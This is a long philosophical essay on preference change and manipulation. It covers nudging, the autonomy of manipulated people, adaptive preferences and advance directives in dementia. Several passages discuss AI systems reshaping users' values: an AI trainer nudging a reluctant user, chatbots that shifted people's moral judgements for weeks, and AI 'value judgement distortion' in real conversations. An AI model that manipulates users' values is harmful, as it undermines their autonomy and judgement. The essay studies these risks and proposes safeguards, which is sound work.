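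In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends a principle with a similar name, *Desire Reflection*. He suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the principle informally by saying that if something is desirable whatever the answer to some question, it is desirable before one knows the answer. Suppose a woman has a job offer in another city and will learn tomorrow whether her sister is moving there. The job is worth 8 to her if her sister moves and 6 if not, and staying put is worth 5. She will want the job tomorrow whatever she learns, so she should want it today.

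Arntzenius used Desire Reflection to compare theories of rational choice. He argued that standard evidential decision theory violates the principle and that standard causal decision theory does not. The first rates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it, and the second by what the act would bring about. In a note in the published version of *No Regrets*, he explains that a person may foresee a change in her tastes without violating the principle. Joyce (2009) gives a weak form of it, explicitly limited to desires that have changed only because the person has taken in new evidence.

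With that limit, the principle is hard to deny. *Desire Reflection* sketches a proof of it from the reflection principle for beliefs, assuming that nothing like a knock on the head happens in between. The woman with the job offer cares about the same things on both days and only learns where her sister will live, whereas the teenage mother comes to care about somebody new between fourteen and fifteen.

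Philip Pettit suggested that Harman had refuted Reflection for Desires only where love explains the later preference. Harman replied that once the general principle is false, there is no reason to believe it in other cases. But the derivation from beliefs does provide a reason in cases where only the person's information changes. Harman has a stronger case for denying that love is the only exception. In one of Parfit's cases, a patient would rather have a fairly painful operation on Sunday than a more painful one on Saturday. When he wakes up on Sunday, unable to remember whether he has had the Saturday operation, he hopes that he has, because then the pain would be over. He has learned nothing new about how much either operation hurts. Some philosophers call his preference on Sunday irrational, but Harman thinks it may be as reasonable as his earlier one.

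A person should defer to a later self about facts only if she expects that self to be better informed and unimpaired. To defer about desires, she must also expect that self to want something different only because of what she has learned. Tom can defer to the father he would become about how tiring small children are, but not automatically about whether a child matters more than his friends. Marta has little reason to defer to her manipulated self about either facts or desires.

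### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and employers can use later approval to justify influencing people. A *nudge* presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without removing the others, such as putting fruit at the front of a canteen. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, says this standard is meant to constrain paternalism. A nudge should work like a satellite navigation device, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination.

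Many cases are easy. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits because of the graphic pictures on cigarette packets. He approves of the pictures both before and after he quits, so it makes no difference which judgement we use. Scholars disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent agreed that they did. The economist Robert Sugden objects that the question was easy to say yes to and began by telling people that many others had such problems. He would rather count how many people use devices that restrain them, such as the button that let customers of one British betting firm lock their own accounts. About 3,000 of the firm's 2.7 million online users did so each week.

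The standard gives less guidance when people have no settled preference beforehand. Sunstein describes Mary, whose employer enrols her by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no wish to switch. Had the default been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one just as much. Because Mary would approve of either default, Sunstein concludes that the employer has to consider more directly which plan would be better for her, although the standard would still rule out a plan she hated.

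Sugden doubts that people's later approval is even as stable as this. Sunstein has another character, Thomas, who agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he might lose without it. Sugden points out that Thomas could read a website shortly before surgery that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how the options are described, the doctor cannot use it to decide how to describe them. Temptation raises a similar problem about timing. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes wanting five minutes on social media at one o'clock, wanting thirty once he has logged on, and wishing at half past one he had stopped after five. Anyone who relies on his later approval therefore has to specify when he gives it.

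Pettigrew's main objection concerns changes that last. He imagines that he is firmly opposed to adopting a child and that his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child. When officials reveal what they did, he says he is happy they did it, because raising this child is now the most important thing in his life. Their methods pass the test, so the test seems too weak. The influence has produced the approval that is supposed to justify it, much as the teenage mother's choice would produce her reason for being glad.

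Sunstein recognises the danger and quotes the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith finally loves Big Brother. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, report that several critics see preferences shaped by the nudge as a serious obstacle to nudging. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no single answer for transformative choices, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, though they recognise that the two lives may be hard to compare.

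Requiring the later person to be well informed does not solve the problem. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on Cardiff University's Open for Debate blog, Pettigrew considers a version of the test in which the person has all the relevant facts, plenty of time and no biases. The adoptive father would still approve, because his love for the child does not rest on a mistake. Marta would also still approve if the man has changed her values. To discount her approval, a critic would have to show what was wrong with the influence itself.

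### Approval before and after

Pettigrew considers a stronger test, which requires the person's informed approval both before and after the nudge. Officials could not always ask beforehand, since some nudges only work if people don't notice them, but the test already concerns what someone would say under ideal conditions. The stronger test rules out the forced adoption, because Pettigrew would have refused in advance. It also rules out Marta's manipulation. Carroll and colleagues explore a related objective for AI systems, which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable.

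The test can be too strict. Sunstein's character Jonathan likes to make phone calls while driving. A set of vivid warnings persuades him to stop, and he can no longer imagine why anyone would take the risk. If he had simply been unaware of the danger, an informed version of his earlier self would have welcomed the warnings, and they would pass. But suppose that he knew the accident figures, thought the calls were worth it, and would have objected to anyone trying to frighten him. The warnings then fail, even if they are accurate and he is sincerely grateful for them. (The danger to other drivers would justify the warnings anyway, so we have to imagine that he is risking only his own neck.)

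A defender of the test could say that a man who understands a risk and accepts it should be left alone. That has some force in Jonathan's case. But requiring prior approval gives his earlier self a veto, however little thought went into his values. Few changes of value would pass, because people seldom approve in advance of values they don't yet hold.

The test can also be too permissive. Pettigrew gives a case, which he and Bykvist have both used in different versions, of someone who prefers parenthood throughout but would come to value both lives less if she became a parent. We can call her Nora and give her these invented figures:

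| Standpoint | Life as a parent | Childless life |
|---|---|---|
| Nora now | 8 | 7 |
| Nora later, if childless | 8 | 7 |
| Nora later, if a parent | 3 | 1 |

Nora would approve of a nudge towards parenthood beforehand, because she values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 7, and afterwards, because she would then value them at 3 and 1. But the nudge would move her from a life she would go on valuing at 7 to one she would value at 3. Pettigrew thinks the nudge is wrong. His weighted sum, where w is the weight of her present values, gives parenthood 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w and childlessness 7, so she should stay childless unless w is more than four-fifths.

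Nora's case is also a problem for a principle that Harman left open. Under this principle, someone should perform an action if she would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not having done it. Harman's cases don't challenge this, because the girl and Stevie's parents would be glad either way. But Nora would be glad to be a parent and would slightly regret staying childless. If her later attitudes are reasonable, the principle implies that she should have the child.

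Whether that advice is bad depends on what Nora's score of 3 means. If it means that she would be miserable as a parent, and she hadn't taken this into account when she gave parenthood 8, then her prior approval wasn't properly informed. But she may know exactly how she would feel and want to raise a child anyway, as someone might choose to write a difficult book knowing that they would come to care less about books. In that case all her possible selves agree, and it is much less obvious that the nudge would wrong her.

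## Evaluations made by a manipulated mind

Nora's possible selves all prefer parenthood, but Marta's present and later selves disagree about the manipulated life. Most people who hear her story probably side with the present Marta. Their reasoning might go like this:

1. The man's manipulation produced the later Marta's approval.
2. Approval that manipulation has produced is no evidence that a life is good.
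3. Manipulation did not produce the present Marta's disapproval.
4. So the present disapproval should prevail.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because someone who hasn't been manipulated can still be a poor judge. A three-year-old who hates olives hasn't been manipulated, but her opinion of them isn't worth much. The argument also needs the premise that Marta can competently judge a life she has never lived. Some of her disapproval may just be attachment to what she is used to, and the same may be true of people who refused the experience machine.

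According to the second premise, the later Marta's approval is no evidence that her life is good. Whether that is true depends on whether she would also have approved of a bad life. The premise doesn't imply that she is wrong, so it doesn't make the mistake of rejecting an opinion because of where it came from. An opinion produced by manipulation can still be true, as when a man frightens his wife with an invented story about a neighbour who turns out to be dangerous after all.

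Suppose, with invented figures, that an old friend thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Marta's new life is good for her. Left to herself, Marta would approve of a good life 80 per cent of the time and of a bad one 20 per cent of the time. If she then says she approves, the friend should raise the probability to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

If the man can get her to approve 95 per cent of the time whatever the life is like, her approval leaves the probability that the life is good at 30 per cent. Few manipulators are that effective. If he could make her content with a bad life only 70 per cent of the time, her approval would raise the probability to about 37 per cent. So the premise is strictly true only of a perfect manipulator, and for anyone else her approval is weak evidence. It also matters what he wanted her to approve of. He presumably doesn't care whether she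 enjoys her garden, so if she says she does, the friend can believe her.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that can change what people want. What people buy or spend time on does not by itself show that such a system is good for them. The more the system influences their preferences, the more its defenders need independent measures of well-being.

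The reasoning above treats Marta's approval as evidence. On the satisfaction reading, though, getting what she wants makes Marta's life good, no matter how she came to want it, so the second premise could be true but irrelevant. Anyone who wants to discount the later Marta's desires, and not just her testimony, has to explain why manipulation takes away their authority, which requires some account of what manipulation is.

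### Three accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to change the mind of a woman called Tonya. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Most people would call at least some of these manipulation, but a definition that covers them is hard to find.

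Some philosophers think manipulation bypasses reason. That would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine, but Tonya goes on deliberating while Irving manipulates her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum say instead that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits Marta, who doesn't notice that the man is selecting the facts she hears, but it leaves out a teenager who openly nags his parents for a phone. If we count every non-rational influence as manipulation, we have to include frightening pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a date.

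Massimo Renzo has recently proposed that manipulators exploit their victims' ability to reason. On his account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has. Marta may weigh everything the man tells her sensibly and still reach the conclusion he wants. But to apply the account we have to know what reasons she has, and the present Marta thinks she has strong reasons to see her friends, while the later one thinks she has none.

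A second group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery that gives the victim a faulty belief, emotion or desire. Iago tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, and a guilt trip tricks someone into feeling more guilt than the situation deserves. Trickery theorists disagree about whether the result must be faulty by the manipulator's own standards or simply faulty. Suppose the man sincerely believes that Marta will be better off under his direction. By the first standard, he hasn't manipulated her into wanting it. By the second, we can say that he has only if we already know that her new desire is faulty, which would make the argument for ignoring her approval circular. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account and argues that it fails.

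The third approach treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who doubts that a drug is his best option but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. The man could put similar pressure on Marta by sulking whenever she meets a friend. Pressure is a better explanation of why she stays at home than of why she is glad to. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow, for example, thought that a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on a supposed weakness.

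We can accept the first premise without a complete definition of manipulation. The man hides what he is doing and punishes Marta for resisting, and neither fact depends on whether her new life is good. His tactics are ordinary, but by the end he has changed most of what she cares about, which is closer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global manipulation. Philosophers of free will have mostly discussed global manipulation, often using examples in which the manipulator is a neurosurgeon or brainwasher.

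### Does it matter where a value came from?

Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase her competing ones. Beth now works as Ann does and enjoys it just as much.

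If a person's autonomy, or self-government, depends only on what her mind is like now, Ann and Beth must be equally autonomous. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) calls such theories internalist and prefers historical theories, which also consider how a person came to have her values. He notes that Frankfurt seems to have accepted that such twins do not differ, at least in free action and responsibility. Many philosophers reject that view of responsibility, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), which discusses another victim called Beth.

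An internalist could look for some ability that Beth has lost. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control can no longer reflect critically on their implanted desires. But Weimer points out that the brainwashers don't have to remove that ability. They can make the new values so central that Beth uses them to judge everything else and rarely reflects on the values themselves, even though she can reflect as well as she ever did.

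On Mele's account, Beth's new values are not authentically hers because they arrived in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and as a result she can't get rid of them. Ann may be equally unable to stop loving philosophy, but she came to love it by using those capacities. Marta's case is harder because she listens to the man, thinks about what he says and gradually agrees, rather than having him operate on her brain at night. We could say that he bypasses her capacities by controlling what she can apply them to, but by that standard a strict religious school might bypass its students' capacities too.

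Even if Beth's values are not authentically hers, they may be good values. In another pair of Mele's cases, manipulators implant a devoted father's values in Paul, who takes out a loan the same day to pay for his daughter's first year at college. Pat, who acquired such values in the ordinary way, makes the same decision. Many people would give only Pat moral credit for the decision. But it would be strange to tell Paul that he should stop caring about his daughter because of how he came to care.

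Ann is also useful because her opinion of the working life is evidence even if Beth's isn't. Marta could look for a counterpart to Ann, perhaps a woman who freely decided to let her husband run everything and is content. The woman's testimony might correct some of Marta's guesses about what such a life is like. But she couldn't tell Marta much about having somebody else take over one's mind, which is what Marta mainly objects to.

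John Christman has tried to build a person's history into a test that she can apply herself. In his original version, a desire was autonomous if she approved of how it developed, or would have approved if she had considered it, without being irrational or ignorant about herself. In later work he asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire after thinking about it in light of how it arose. She is alienated from it if she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable account of her life.

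Suppose someone shows the later Marta the man's diary, in which he planned it all. If she is horrified and can no longer see her devotion to him as part of her own story, the devotion fails the test. But she may say that he went to a great deal of trouble and that she is lucky he did. Weimer objects that how a person responds to such a discovery depends on the mind she has now. Beth's brainwashers could also make her grateful to the dean. Christman requires that nothing distort the person's reflection, but Marta's earlier and later selves disagree about whether her gratitude is a distortion.

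Such tests may also be too strict for people whom nobody has manipulated. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* considers the objection that they demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Few of us know where we got our attitudes to money or punctuality, and some people might feel alienated from a perfectly good value if they learned where it came from.

An autonomous history may not be enough either. In another of Mele's cases, an addiction researcher deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous and finds she can't stop wanting the drug. Her craving developed autonomously, but she no longer possesses it autonomously. Mele once proposed that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she could get rid of it or doesn't rationally judge that she should. The researcher fails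 this condition, but the later Marta can easily meet it because she has no wish to lose her devotion.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew explains why this difficulty recurs but doesn't offer a solution. Many accounts of autonomy require people to endorse their own preferences on reflection, but they don't specify when. If people must endorse their preferences while they have them, a contented addict is autonomous. If they must endorse them earlier, someone who reluctantly adopts a child and comes to love it isn't autonomous. Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of her selves. Marta may have lost control of her life as a whole, while the later Marta, considered alone, pursues what she cares about. Interfering might then restore Marta's autonomy over her whole life but reduce the autonomy of her later self.

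### Liking what one can get

A manipulator doesn't always have to instil values. If the man drives Marta's friends away, she may decide by herself that they were tedious. Jon Elster called such preferences *adaptive* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He distinguished them from preferences produced by deliberate character planning, in which someone sets out to want less. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, merely because the grapes are out of reach.

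This gives us a reason to discount some of the later Marta's opinions without having to define manipulation. Her low opinion of her friends results from their absence, and she would probably like them again if they came back, so her opinion is weak evidence of how good their company was.

Yet people often adjust their preferences to what they can have, and it often does them good. The mountaineer who fell ill and became absorbed in chess may never have decided to change his interests. Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that we can identify these by whether the person endorses them. This seems right about the mountaineer but helps less with Marta, whose endorsement is also in doubt. Carroll and colleagues cite Elster for the broader claim that having changing preferences is itself irrational,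 and Bruckner against it. If that claim were true, the mountaineer would be irrational too, which is hard to believe.

The mountaineer's illness made it impossible for him to return to his old life, but the man is still keeping Marta from hers and could stop. So before deciding how much her later preference counts, we can restore her options and see whether she still has that preference.

### What the manipulated person can say back

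The later Marta has an obvious reply to the third premise. Her earlier disapproval also had outside causes, even if no manipulator produced it. Her parents prized independence, her school taught her to distrust people who give orders, and a friend's bad marriage frightened her at twenty. She didn't choose any of these influences. If outside causes discredit a value, they discredit her earlier values as well as her later ones. She may add that the earlier influences deluded her about what matters and that the man cured her of the delusion.

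Philosophers of free will use a more general version of this argument. In one of Mele's stories, a goddess creates an embryo so that the man it becomes will bring about a certain event thirty years later. He grows up normally, and no one interferes with him again. *Incompatibilists*, who think nobody acts freely if earlier events determine everything we do, ask how he differs from anyone else in a world like that. Everyone's character there, like his, would come from causes they didn't control.

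In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada gives two explanations of why victims of brainwashing seem unfree. Incompatibilists say we notice that the victim lacks ultimate control over what she does, while many of their opponents say we notice the damage to her psychological capacities. If only ultimate control matters, Marta's two selves are equally badly off, since neither is the ultimate source of her values, but if the damage matters, one may be in much better condition than the other. The replies to the later Marta are all attempts to find such a difference.

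One reply appeals to how the values were acquired. A small child has few values of her own, so her parents have to give her some to start with. Marta was a grown woman with settled values, and the man replaced them by methods she would have resisted if she had noticed. A decent upbringing also leaves a child better able to question what she learned, while he made questioning harder. These differences are real, but they don't hold in every case. Some parents bring up children to be unable to leave a sect, and grief can overturn an adult's values without anyone having done wrong. The later Marta may also accept every fact about how her values changed and say that she doesn't care. Those facts show that the man wronged her, but they aren't enough to show that she misjudges her life.

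Another reply is that the present Marta can change her mind more easily. She can listen to the man's case, meet people who live as he recommends, and come back if she dislikes it. The later Marta sees nobody he disapproves of. If her approval faded after six months away from him, that would suggest it had depended on his constant attention. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* similarly proposes that changes of preference shaped by AI systems should be reversible and open to challenge. But many good changes are hard to undo. Parents can't readily stop loving their children, and someone who has learned to read can't look at a word without reading it. The test is also hard to keep fair. If Marta spends the six months with her old friends and returns to her old views, the man can say that they manipulated her.

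The more promising reply is to compare how each Marta responds to reasons, by asking what would change her mind. The present Marta might drop part of her objection if she learned that her friends had been exploiting her, or that women in similar arrangements kept their own judgement. The later Marta may interpret anything the man does in his favour. If he is kind, she concludes that he loves her, and if he is cruel, that he is helping her to improve. Her approval would then tell us little, because almost nothing about her life could change it. This test doesn't depend on which self came first, so the present Marta could fail it too. If she would call any dependence on another person slavery, whatever anyone told her, her disapproval would also be poor evidence.

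However, the reply doesn't cover every case. Beth reasons as well as Ann does, and the man might likewise leave Marta's judgement intact and change only what she cares about. She would then have no error to correct, and she may not conclude that her values are bad just because she acquired them through manipulation.

As in Arneson's pill case, the present Marta can still refuse because she has values now and doesn't want to lose them. That entitles her to resist becoming the later Marta, but it doesn't by itself justify overruling the later Marta once she exists. A friend who wanted to take her away from the man against her will would need further reasons, such as harm that she would recognise herself, or signs that she can no longer think clearly about him. The argument in premises doesn't separate these claims. It gives good support to the claim that Marta may resist the change, but only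 conditional support to the claim that others may overrule her afterwards.

### Diana and the personal trainer

Nearly everyone trusts the earlier self in Marta's case, but an example from Carroll and colleagues may favour the later self. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

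Tired Diana has the same scores as natural Bob in the conspiracy example, and energised Diana has the same scores as conspiracy theorist Bob. The possible actions and their effects on the person's state of mind also match. Yet many readers will probably trust the changed self in Diana's case and the original self in Bob's. Carroll and colleagues are more cautious. They say one could argue for energised Diana because she better represents Diana's "higher self", but they worry that the nudges would be paternalistic. In their rough assessment of the examples, they mark nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable.

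Their argument requires only that the two cases could have different right answers. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. A rule that receives only the formal description gets the same input in both cases, so it must give the same recommendation, which will be wrong in one of them. This is true of any such rule, whether it goes by the first self, the last self or a weighted sum.

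Someone who thinks that the trainer should leave Diana alone can accept the same answer for both. But the same numbers also fit a boy who hates reading lessons now and will be glad, once he can read, that his teacher insisted. Unless we think that every reluctant pupil should be left alone, or that every contented convert is right, we need to consider something besides the numbers.

One could object that the description is incomplete and should include whatever makes Diana different from Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly depends on this. They reply that including everything that matters would be very hard in practice, especially as scores. They also think a system could plausibly learn the same or very similar scores in two such different situations. This is particularly likely if scores from different states of mind have no common scale.

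Most people would also want to know how the change came about. Perhaps Diana installed the trainer on a Sunday, when she was rested, and told it to ignore her complaints on bad evenings, whereas Bob asked for nothing like that. We might then ask how the new state of mind affects a person's judgement. Exercise usually leaves Diana able to notice a sore knee and stop, while Bob may start to treat every objection as part of the plot. It would also help to know whether Diana still approves once the effect has worn off, because if she is still glad the next morning, her approval doesn't depend on being flushed with exercise.

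These additions distinguish the two stories, but a rule has to use them correctly. We could add rested Diana to the model as a third state of mind with her own scores. She would outvote tired Diana only if we had some reason to give her opinion more weight, and that reason could not come from her scores. It might be that rested Diana was thinking clearly and considering both kinds of evening. Historical theories of autonomy and tests of responsiveness try to make this sort of judgement about people precise.

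### When a change of value is legitimate

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. She wants AI systems to avoid causing illegitimate changes, but also to avoid preventing legitimate ones. Marta's case makes the second aim easy to forget. A friend who protected her from every new influence at twenty would have kept the man away, but would also have prevented most of what she might have learned by forty.

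Ammann's main criterion is how far a person determines the process of change herself. Diana scores well on it if she chose the trainer and can dismiss it, and Marta scores badly. The criterion also allows for degrees, which seems right, since hardly anyone directs all of her own development. But it raises Pettigrew's question of which self must determine the process. Marta might have freely moved in with the man, knowing that he would change her, and then been unable to reconsider a year later.

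A different approach limits how much a system may change people, without asking whether they direct the process. Kanwal and Tran call this *bounded influence*. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances between a person's preferences at one step and at the next. Their proposal sets a limit B on the total and a limit δ on each step:

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + … ≤ B, with every d ≤ δ.

As an invented example, suppose B is 1 and δ is 0.1. If the man moved Marta's preferences by 0.02 a month for four years, the total would be 0.96, within both limits. A friend who told her in one evening what he had been doing might move them by 0.3, which exceeds δ. The limits are meant for AI systems rather than friends, and Kanwal and Tran recognise that the right amount of change depends on the setting. In education, for example, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. A cap could prevent some of the worst changes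 without our having to decide who is right. But because it measures only how far and how fast a person moved, it can't distinguish a lesson from a deception that moves them by the same amount at the same speed.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether chatbots could make some people's moral judgements stricter and other people's more lenient, with a third group as a control. At three points in time, participants rated how immoral certain behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved. The chatbots shifted moral judgements in the intended direction, and the shifts were still present after 14 days. This is some evidence that short conversations can have lasting effects on people's values, or at least on their stated judgements. It doesn't show that the chatbots manipulated anybody, because good arguments can also have lasting effects.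 A more revealing experiment would vary the quality of the arguments and test whether bad ones moved people as much as good ones.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for harmful influence in people's real conversations with AI systems. One of its categories is *value judgement distortion*, in which the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values. Applying this definition strictly is hard, because a user who now agrees with the AI may have abandoned her authentic values or may just have discovered that she was wrong. But the definition also includes cases where the AI gives a confident moral verdict and the user adopts it without critical engagement, which are easier to spot. If Marta asked a chatbot whether to drop a friend, and dropped the friend because it told her to, a reader could notice that without knowing which of her values were authentic.

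## Wishes that bind a later self in dementia and mental illness

Doctors sometimes have to decide the same day which of a patient's states of mind to obey, while Marta's friends can argue for years about which Marta to believe. A patient with dementia may want something that she firmly rejected in writing while she was well, and a patient in a manic episode may refuse treatment that she asked for in advance. Illness has changed what each patient wants, without anyone manipulating her.

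### Margo's directive

An *advance directive* is a document in which someone states how she wants doctors to treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. The best-known example in philosophy concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, recounts that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in a seemingly random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

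Dworkin thought her doctors should follow the directive, both for her own good and out of respect for her choice. He distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential* interests are interests in having good experiences, such as Margo's pleasure in painting. *Critical* interests are interests in having the things one values or cares about become real, whether or not one experiences them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat to survive. We can still preserve the boat for his sake after he dies. Margo's wish not to end her life in a condition she found degrading is also a critical interest.

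Dworkin's argument about autonomy in dementia depends on why we let people make bad choices. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) rejects this because we also respect choices that people themselves believe are against their interests, such as smoking when they would rather not smoke. He thinks autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her life by her own values. Someone who decides in advance how doctors should treat her in dementia uses that ability, because she is deciding what sort of life she will have led. Dworkin calls the right to make such decisions *precedent autonomy*. It covers only actual decisions about the situation that has arisen, so relatives can't invoke it just because refusing treatment would have been in character for the patient.

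The two arguments together rely on roughly these premises:

1. Margo is the same person as the woman who signed the directive.
2. Her critical interests remain hers after she has forgotten them, and other people can still serve them.
3. She can no longer form new critical interests or direct her life by her own values.
4. Her critical interests matter more than her experiential ones.

If all four are true, the antibiotics would give her more pleasant days but sacrifice something that matters more to her. Dworkin also accepts that if a patient with severe dementia pleaded for treatment she earlier refused, respecting her autonomy would mean denying it. He allows that doctors might be unable to bring themselves to refuse her, or might have other good reasons not to, but he says they would then be violating her autonomy.

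### What Dresser and Jaworska deny

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that the past interests of patients who can no longer decide for themselves should not guide their treatment, because a doctor's decision can affect only the present and the future. On this view, it may be sad if Margo's earlier self doesn't get the ending she wanted, but there is no point in serving interests that are now past. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

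The example of the sailor's boat is a good answer to the claim that nobody can satisfy past interests. It is less convincing as a reason to let Margo die, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, while Margo would lose the life she is enjoying. Someone can therefore accept that her earlier wish still counts but think that her present interests outweigh it.

In her 1986 article, Dresser also questioned whether a patient whose mind has changed drastically is still the person who signed the directive. On some theories, a person survives only as long as enough memories, beliefs and traits connect her with her earlier self. If dementia breaks those connections, the directive is one person's instruction to let somebody else die. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and admitted that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. But if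 Margo is a new person, it is also unclear why she should own the earlier woman's house or be married to her husband.

Jeff McMahan has a more moderate version, in which Margo is the same person as the earlier woman, who nonetheless has less reason to be concerned about her because so little connects them psychologically. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that McMahan still sides with the earlier self, partly because he doubts that a severely demented patient has a strong interest in staying alive.

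Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's reasoning but denies that dementia always destroys the ability to form critical interests. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that many patients with Alzheimer's disease can still *value* things. A person who values something, rather than merely wanting it, thinks she is right to value it, her sense of her own worth depends on it, and it matters to her apart from how it makes her feel. A patient who once prized independence above everything may lose that concern but still value her family. Her memory may be too poor to plan time with them, but someone else can arrange the visit. Jaworska thinks that autonomy depends mainly on having values, and that other people can help a patient act on them.

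This is a strong reply on behalf of the patient who values her family. It is harder to tell whether it applies to Margo. Firlik's description shows that she was happy and kept painting, but not whether she painted because it mattered to her or only because she liked doing it. Her doctors would have to find out, perhaps by watching whether she took pride in the picture or was ashamed when it went wrong.

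Seana Shiffrin sets the requirement lower. She thinks the ability to control one's experience by making choices deserves protection even if those choices express no deeper values, and Margo evidently has that ability. Jaworska also argues that critical interests don't always matter more, even for patients who cannot value anything. A few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, but refusing the antibiotics would deprive the patient of everything she has left. This seems to me the best reason for treating Margo, because it lets us accept that she is the same person and that her earlier wish still counts, while giving that wish less weight.

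### Values that a disease has left behind

A defender of Dworkin could reply that Margo's present wishes are not really hers. Carter develops this reply with the example of someone who expresses strange values while on a hallucinogenic drug and would not want others to hold her to them afterwards. According to BioEdge (2025), a recent article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* makes a similar argument about dementia. The article points out that patients do not choose what they forget. The disease determines which values remain, so we shouldn't conclude that a patient has stopped caring about the others.

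*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* treats dementia as a transformative experience, argues that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate, and recommends placing less confidence in advance directives. According to the paper, clinicians already tend to follow what patients want after the disease has begun.

A change can be transformative without being legitimate, since Marta's manipulation would transform her too. Nor is a change illegitimate just because nobody chose it. The mountaineer who fell ill and took up chess did not choose to lose interest in mountains, and we don't tell him that he still cares about them. Margo's case may differ because he could think about his old life and find that it no longer attracted him, while she may be unable to bring hers to mind. That is a reason not to treat her silence as a change of mind, but a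 much weaker reason to dismiss the values she still has, which were often part of her earlier life too.

Carter therefore rejects Dworkin's standard of overall integrity. Illness and accident disrupt most people's plans, and people reasonably stop caring about things that once seemed essential. At eighteen, Carter was sure her life would be incomplete without a career in music, but she later gave up that belief without regret. She adapts Christman's test of whether a person feels alienated from a desire, and concludes that Margo has an authentic preference for painless life-saving treatment. In her view, doctors should still consult directives but may overrule them.

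There are practical reasons for caution too. People who write directives are predicting life in a condition they have never experienced, and healthy people have predicted life on dialysis poorly. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, cites such shortcomings and the duty to protect people with disabilities in arguing for limits on what directives can control. Neither point would persuade a woman who foresaw that she would be content and still refused treatment in advance. On a present-aim theory, she may have had most reason to sign. But her doctor decides years later, and the decision affects a patient who no longer shares those aims.

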